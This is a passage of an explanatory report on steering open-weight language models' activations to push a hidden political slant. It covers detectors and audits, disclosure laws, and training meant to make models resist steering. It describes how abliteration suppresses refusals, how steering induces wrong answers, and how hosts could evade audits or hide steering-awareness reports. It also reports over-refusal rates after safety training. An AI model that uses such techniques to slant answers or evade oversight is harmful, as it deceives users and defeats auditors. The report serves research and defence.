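Someone with access to the running model has more evidence than the text alone. According to the proof in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, almost certainly no prompt produces the activations of a steered model, and *Steering Awareness* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned to detect their own steering did so up to 95.5% of the time. But a published post contains only text, and running it through an unsteered copy of the model doesn't recover the activations of the model that wrote it.

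### Possible traces in the wording

Lower coherence is the most obvious possible sign of steered text. Strong steering produces broken or repetitive text that anyone can spot, but an operator has no reason to publish it. Moderate steering can reduce coherence only slightly. When Pan and colleagues steered a model toward values such as social justice, GPT-4o's average rating of its fluency fell from 4.16 to about 4.0 out of 5, and many people write less fluently than that.

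Unusual word choices are a second possible sign of steering. Adarsh and colleagues also found more metaphors in 76% of their combinations of model and behavior, and more repetition in 61%. Formality fell in 46% but rose in 30%, so a detector couldn't rely on it. They again compared steered text with unsteered text, and most of their vectors were nonpolitical. A political vector should also change how often a model uses words such as "burden" and "safeguard" for a tax, but an instruction to oppose the tax would do the same, and people who oppose the tax choose their words in the same way.

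Invented quotations, like those in Tam's steered text, are easier to check than style. Nobody seems to have measured whether steering makes them more common. A fake quotation is a good reason to distrust a post, whether a person or a model wrote it.

### What a slant probe measures

The probes that researchers use to find a political direction can also score a suspicious text, but a high score is not evidence of steering. Tam trained her probe on tweets from members of Congress, so it also gives partisan scores to partisan writing by people. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) reports average scores of −0.086 for Democratic tweets and 0.080 for Republican ones. A post that scores 0.08 could come from a Republican senator, a model told to write like one, or a steered model.

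Slant scores are more useful for auditing a host, because an auditor can collect as many answers as needed. Kim and colleagues propose using their probes for this kind of monitoring. Suppose an assistant normally favors one framing of a question in 50% of its answers, and a steering vector raises this to 55%. An auditor could not detect the shift from a single answer, but would have an 80% chance of detecting it with about 1,600 answers from the service and 1,600 from a reference copy of the model. The test is cheap, but it requires a trustworthy reference copy and could miss a slant that the host applies only to certain users. It would also detect a slant that came from a hidden prompt or from fine-tuning, which helps if the aim is to protect users rather than to identify the technique.

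### Why most alarms can be false

Even a very accurate detector makes many false accusations when it searches for something rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of steered posts and wrongly flags 1% of all others, on a platform where 1% of posts are steered. Among 10,000 posts, 100 are steered, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 99 of the other 9,900. Of its 194 flags, only 95 are right, or 49%. In general,

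share of flags that are right = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

where s is the share of steered posts the detector catches, f is the share of other posts it wrongly flags, and p is the share of posts that are steered. If 10% of posts were steered, 91% of the flags would be right. If 0.1% were, only 9% would be.

Pletenev's probe scored far below these accuracy figures on gently steered text, and detectors of machine text also score below them on unfamiliar writing. At the setting in the table above, the sparse-autoencoder detector catches 89% of machine-written texts and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 1% of posts were machine-written and the detector performed equally well on posts, about 15% of those it flagged would be machine-written.

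Several posts from the same account give much stronger evidence than one. In the imaginary example, steered posts are 95 times as likely as others to be flagged, so each flag raises the odds that the account is steered 95-fold. The odds start at 1 to 99, rise to about even after one flag, and reach about 91 to 1 after two. This assumes that an account's posts are either all steered or all not, and that the detector's errors are independent. The errors often won't be independent, because a person whose normal style resembles a machine's may be flagged repeatedly.

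Trokhymovych and colleagues saw a large gain of this kind. On the real Twitter accounts, one of their detectors had an AUC of 0.72 for single posts, 0.97 when its scores were averaged over 20 posts from an account, and 0.99 when all available posts were used. These accounts were fairly easy to catch because they used older models and had originally been found through posts that gave them away. The team advises against automatically banning accounts based on such scores.

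### Accounts that act together

Coordination is separate from machine authorship, since a person acting alone can post AI-written text and paid staff can run a network of accounts without AI. To find coordination, investigators look for accounts that post on the same schedule, reply to the same people, follow one another or were created at the same time. These patterns come from running many accounts, so they don't depend on whether the text came from a steered model, a prompted model or a person.

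Older detection systems combined such clues with a basic analysis of the text. Trokhymovych and colleagues cite evidence that these systems do poorly against sophisticated bots that use language models, and note that platforms have made it harder for outsiders to get data on accounts. Platforms are therefore best able to find coordinated networks, because they can see login and device records that outside researchers can't. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko recommend treating a text detector's result as one piece of evidence alongside what is known about the account and its network.

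Coordination also isn't proof of deception, because campaign volunteers and advocacy groups often openly post the same message on the same day. These methods don't help detect a slanted assistant, which answers its users in private and needs no fake accounts.

### Disclosure rules

Disclosure laws instead require people who use AI to say so. Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, companies must tell people when they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must say that it is artificial. Publishers of AI-generated text meant to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The article also applies to open-source systems.

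The Act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties, though EU legislators later moved to delay the machine-readable marking requirement for generators already on the market.

The duties apply equally to steered and prompted text. An honest label would say that an AI wrote an answer, but Article 50 doesn't require the host to disclose that it tilted the answer toward one side. The policy statement the FTC proposed in July is closer to that problem because it addresses undisclosed ideological distortion.

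In the US, the rules on AI in political advertising come mainly from the states. Their laws on political deepfakes mostly cover realistic fake images, audio or video, and many apply only to material about candidates shortly before an election. They usually would not cover a written argument for or against a carbon tax.

Political advertisers often failed to label AI-made ads in the 2026 midterm campaign. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) counted at least 164 political ads made or enhanced with AI as of September 4. In October, Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reported that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. Franz and Ridout's *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026) attributes the missing labels to a patchwork of state laws, and Goldin's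 *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (2026) found that those laws hadn't solved the problem.

These counts all date from before the vote, and they don't measure how often the law was broken, because an unlabeled ad may have been legal where it ran. They are also counts of ads, whose sponsors generally have to identify themselves and can face penalties. The operator of a covert network is already hiding its identity, so it has even less reason to add a label.

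## Whether safeguards in the weights can limit steering

The usual safeguards in open-weight models do little against viewpoint steering because developers designed them to stop other kinds of misuse. Training can change how a model responds to a steering vector, but most of the evidence concerns refusals, and nobody has shown that training can keep a determined operator from shifting a model's politics.

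### What the usual safeguards block

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, typically with examples that pair such requests with refusals. It affects only the requests a model treats as harmful, and a request for an essay against a carbon tax is rarely one of them. Open models already write partisan posts when asked, so an operator usually has no refusal to overcome.

Refusals matter more when the request describes the deception, such as a request for a forged quotation or a fake witness. CopyCop and the network of accounts on X may have found refusals a nuisance, since both used models that refuse less. They got the text they wanted by choosing a different model, apparently without steering.

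Tamper resistance aims to make safety training survive later fine-tuning. One method simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights until the model still refuses afterward. Another makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities. Steering doesn't change the weights, so it triggers neither defense. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that two such defenses didn't reliably protect refusals from changes made while the model runs. Training against those changes recovered part of the protection.

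Even against fine-tuning, it is hard to tell how well tamper resistance works, because studies use different attacks and measures of success. *TamperBench* (2026), which tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, calls this a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation".

Data filtering removes documents on dangerous subjects from the training data so that the model never learns the material. In principle this is the most thorough of the three safeguards, since steering can't bring out knowledge a model doesn't have. It suits specialized knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, which appears in relatively few documents. But political viewpoints come from news, speeches, histories and everyday arguments, and a model trained without those couldn't summarize an election or explain why people disagree about taxes.

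*The Neutral Mask*, Tam's follow-up to her steering experiments, shows how much partisan material a model absorbs before it is trained as an assistant. She gave 84 sentence openings to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had been trained only to predict text. Its completion of "Medicare for All would" described the policy as a disaster, and its completion of an opening about abortion access described access as "a right, not a privilege".

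The three safeguards therefore do almost nothing to limit viewpoint steering, as critics of weight-level protection would expect. Other changes to the weights might still help. The weights determine the activations that a steering vector is added to and how the later layers respond to the sum, so different training can make the same kind of vector more or less effective.

### Refusals that survive changes to the activations

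Refusal in an ordinary model is fragile because it depends heavily on a small number of directions in the activations. Several groups have tried to spread it across more directions.

*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa et al., 2025) compared versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had built safety into its main training. The developers had combined up to four measures: keeping only text that a classifier rated safe, rewriting unsafe passages to be educational or cautionary, tagging text as harmful or safe, and adding dialogues in which the model refuses. The researchers gave each version 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, before and after changing its activations to suppress refusals.

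The version with all four measures still refused most of the harmful prompts and lost the fewest refusals. The version with only filtering and rewriting refused the most at first but later answered many of the same prompts. The researchers conclude that training only on refusals gives the most fragile protection. The large drop in Llama 3.3's refusals fits that conclusion. However, none of the versions they compared used refusal dialogues alone, and Qwen3, another ordinary model, lost no refusals.

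The wording of the refusals may be part of the problem. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, argues that when nearly every refusal in the training data starts the same way, as in "I'm sorry", training pushes the activations in nearly the same direction each time. Labunets measures the variety of first words with a quantity called stable rank, which in this case is simply

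stable rank = 1 / f

where f is the share of refusals that start with the most common word. If they all start with "I", the stable rank is 1. If 16 first words are equally common, it is 16.

To test the idea, Labunets fine-tuned copies of a one-billion-parameter model to refuse chemistry questions. The number of different words that could begin a refusal ranged from one to 16 across the copies, and Labunets compared them once each copy refused about 60% of the time. With more varied wording, the activation changes behind the refusals spread over more directions, and suppressing them removed fewer refusals. Labunets thinks varied wording alone is unlikely to be a complete defense.

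The effect of steering also depends on how a model was trained to refuse. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train three base models, each with eight or nine billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests: imitating good answers, imitating answers that first reason about whether the request is safe, and learning to prefer good answers to bad ones. They then steered the models toward refusing. In Gemma 2 9B, steering cut the share of successful attacks by 18.8 percentage points after the reasoning-based training and by 8 points after plain imitation.

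The choice of model mattered at least as much as the training method. Mild steering cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 35.5% to 16.5% after plain imitation training, and from 31.5% to 24.5% after reasoning-based training. Steering hardly changed Gemma's accuracy under any of the three methods.

Nguyen and colleagues wanted refusals that don't depend on only a few parts of the model, that can be strengthened without harming the model's other abilities, and that developers can correct with small edits. No method met all three aims. The first and last are in tension, because spreading a behavior across the model makes it harder for anyone, including the developer, to change.

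Steering can also affect refusals by accident. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* that steering for traits unrelated to refusal can weaken or strengthen a model's refusals, depending on the trait.

### From refusals to viewpoints

It is uncertain whether the findings on refusal would carry over to politics. Those studies mostly test whether a model keeps refusing when someone removes part of its activations, but a defense against viewpoint steering would have to stop a model from adopting a slant when someone adds to them. A political slant also runs through a whole essay, whereas a refusal can consist of a few stock phrases.

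The best evidence on viewpoints themselves is Tam's comparison of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the released assistant, which Meta had trained further to be helpful and balanced. Given the opening "The Heritage Foundation promotes", the base model continued in the think tank's own voice, while the assistant called it a conservative think tank and listed its positions. Across the 84 openings, the assistant's scores along the partisan direction covered less than a quarter of the base model's range.

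Tam then steered both versions with single features from a sparse autoencoder. One feature responded to Republican attacks on the Biden administration. Adding it made the base model call federal diversity programs "a joke", but the assistant still described them neutrally. Adding a feature for progressive advocacy made the base model write advocacy, while the assistant stayed balanced. She concludes that the later training cut the connection between the model's partisan features and what it writes.

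That conclusion is too strong, because Tam had already reversed some of the same assistant's positions by steering along the full partisan direction. The size of the push may explain the difference. At the highest strength, the feature for attacks on Biden moved the partisan score by about 1.5, while the full direction moved it by 12. The later training may have protected the assistant from small or narrow pushes but not from larger ones. Training for neutrality does seem to change how a model responds to political steering, but steering along the full direction still works on this assistant.

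Further training doesn't always make steering harder. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) measured how well steering for honesty worked on copies of OLMo 3 that its developers had released from each stage of training. In the ordinary assistant, the steering score fell from 1.8 after the first stage of assistant training to 0.3 at the end. In the version trained to reason, it fell from 4.2 to 1.2 after preference training, then rose to 6.4 after reasoning training. These results cover only one model family and one nonpolitical trait, but they are a reason not to assume that newer models will resist steering better.

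### Models that notice steering

Some models occasionally recover from steering without being trained to. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models practical questions while steering them toward unrelated subjects. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B was asked to explain probability but began describing standing, sitting and lying positions. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better answer, although the steering was still on.

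Llama 3.3 70B recovered like this in 3.8% of its responses, and the four smaller models did so in less than 1%. Telling the 70B model to stop if it noticed itself going off topic raised its rate to 14.8%. The researchers also trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on examples of self-correction. It then tried to correct itself more often, but its attempts were no more likely to succeed.

This resistance offers little protection against a political vector. In these tests, steering pulled the answer off topic, which gave the model an error to correct. An essay steered to the right on a carbon tax is still about the carbon tax, so it contains no such error. The operator also writes the prompt and has no reason to tell the model to resist.

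*Steering Awareness* tested whether models can learn to notice steering. The researchers fine-tuned seven models, ranging from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, to report when someone had added a vector to their activations and to name the concept it represented. Training used 500 concepts. It also included random vectors, prompts that suggested the wrong concept, and cases with no vector, so that the models would learn not to report steering every time.

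The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the steering vectors for 121 concepts that were not used in the training, up from 7.9% before the training. It named the right concept 71.2% of the time. None of the models reported a vector when there was none.

The researchers then tested whether noticing helped. They asked five of the models factual questions while steering them toward a particular wrong answer.

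| Model | Vectors noticed after training | Wrong answer given, before training | Wrong answer given, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |

All five models became easier to steer, partly because strong steering often made the original models incoherent, and an incoherent reply didn't count as the intended wrong answer. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's replies were incoherent. The trained models stayed fluent and more often gave the answer they were being pushed toward, which is what an operator would want.

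Detecting a steering vector doesn't help the models resist it, because their training rewarded only reporting the vector, not answering correctly despite it. In Gemma, vectors for different concepts gradually turned toward one shared direction in the later layers, and the model used that direction to produce its report. Nothing canceled the original vector's effect, so it kept influencing the choice of words. The researchers suggest training models to answer correctly while being steered, but they don't know whether a model could learn this and still detect steering. On political questions, the developer would also have to decide which answers count as correct.

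The report is only text, and the operator sees it before anyone else does, so the operator can ignore or delete it. The operator can also avoid asking for a report or use a model without this training.

The report could be more useful in the host case. The assistant's replies might reveal altered activations to an auditor, to a user who knew what to ask, or to a company worried that an intruder or an employee had tampered with its service. A host that wanted to hide its steering could still choose another model or filter the replies. The detector also worked only on vectors that pointed in similar directions to those in its training. The training vectors came from contrasting a concept with neutral words, and a vector that contrasts left with right may point in a quite different direction.

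### What resistance would cost

Training a model to notice steering made it worse at other tasks. Gemma's score on a general-knowledge test fell from 73.9% to 51.1%, and its score on grade-school math problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Applying the new training at 90% strength kept detection intact, but the scores recovered only to 58.0% and 33.2%. The Qwen models' scores fell less. After the training, Qwen 2.5 32B also complied with 23% of harmful requests without any steering, up from 1%.

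Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones. The base version of Gemma 2 9B refused 0.4% of a set of harmless prompts that sound alarming before any safety training, and 31.6% after Nguyen and colleagues trained it to prefer good answers to bad ones. A model trained to be similarly cautious about politics might refuse to help a student preparing for a debate or a charity writing to a legislator.

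True resistance to steering would also hinder people who use steering to study bias or present several viewpoints. McKenzie and colleagues point out that a model cannot distinguish helpful steering from harmful steering.

Developers could also train a model so firmly toward one default viewpoint that it resists others, but it would then serve only people who share that default. The one-sided training that Dierking and colleagues studied also made models stop taking the opposing side when asked. The researchers propose setting a target mix of perspectives and penalizing the model when its answers drift from it, which worked in preliminary tests. This would preserve variety in ordinary use, but nothing suggests it would stop someone from adding a steering vector.

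A developer might instead try to keep control for some people and deny it to others. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model with a separate control channel, through which an operator can turn 844 groups of concepts up or down. The model reads the channel as it writes, but nothing in the conversation can change the channel. This control was stronger than prompting or ordinary steering in comparable models, and it resisted prompts designed to defeat it. In those tests the adversary controlled only the model's inputs, whereas someone who runs the model can also change its activations.

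This design would suit a dishonest host as well as it suits a company that wants to control its assistant whatever users type. Users can sometimes cancel a hidden steering vector by asking for the opposing case, but a control channel that ignores the conversation could prevent this. If the developer released the weights, anyone who downloaded them would also get the control channel.

### Models that are already out

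Any new safeguard would protect only future models. Developers can't recall weights that people have copied, and the models in the political steering studies are already on many people's computers. Kim and colleagues shifted the political slant of Llama 2, a model from 2023, and every remaining copy will still respond to the same vectors.

Older models become less attractive over time because newer and larger ones tend to be more persuasive. An operator who stays with Llama 3.1 8B to avoid a safeguard gives up some persuasive power, and that loss would grow each year if every developer of capable open-weight models adopted a working defense against steering. But an operator needs only one capable model without the defense, and developers in several countries release such models.

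*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) calls preventing unauthorized steering in highly capable open-weight models "an unsolved engineering problem". It suggests releasing models in a form that people can run on their own machines but can't easily modify. That might help if the form also hid the activations, since steering doesn't need to modify the weights. Hiding them would also exclude most of the researchers who have measured political slant inside these models, because they needed the activations.

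### Licenses, hosts and developers' policies

Licenses can forbid uses that safeguards in the weights can't prevent. Meta's acceptable use policy for its Llama 3 models bans disinformation, fake online engagement and passing off the model's output as human writing. Meta can end the license of anyone who breaks these rules, but it can't see what people do with their own copies. CopyCop used Llama 3 despite these rules. Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B come with the Apache 2.0 license, which doesn't limit what people may use them for.

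A license is therefore most useful against identifiable businesses with something to lose, such as a campaign consultancy or a startup that builds an assistant on Llama. It could require them to tell users about any change to the prompt, weights or activations meant to shift the assistant's political views. If the rule covered only steering, a business could avoid disclosure by writing a slanted prompt instead.

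Companies that run open-weight models for customers have more practical control. Most offer only a text interface, so their customers can't steer. Some offer more access. McKenzie and colleagues, for example, searched for features in Llama 3.3 70B through an online service from Goodfire, an interpretability company. A company that lets customers steer can record the vectors they use, test how those vectors change answers to political questions, and close accounts that break its rules. The records and tests give it more evidence than a platform gets from a published post. An operator with suitable hardware can avoid these controls by running the model privately. Steering adds so little computation that a cloud company renting out the hardware would see nothing unusual.

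Sites that distribute models would achieve little by removing steering vectors made for covert propaganda, because a vector is small enough to email and building a new one takes little compute.

Developers of closed models can enforce their policies because they see the requests. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid political campaigning, lobbying and election interference, and the company has closed the accounts of Russian and Iranian operations. These rules may also push some operators toward open-weight models, where no developer sees the requests. Those operators still lose access to the closed models, which are often more persuasive, and have to run the system themselves.

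A developer's usage policy binds its customers but does not stop the developer from slanting its own assistant. Preventing that requires internal controls, such as having a second person approve any steering vector before it reaches users and keeping a dated record of each one. xAI has published Grok's system prompts, and a host could likewise publish its steering vectors, with a plain description of what each is for. Outsiders would still need a way to check that the list was complete, such as an auditor with access to the running system.
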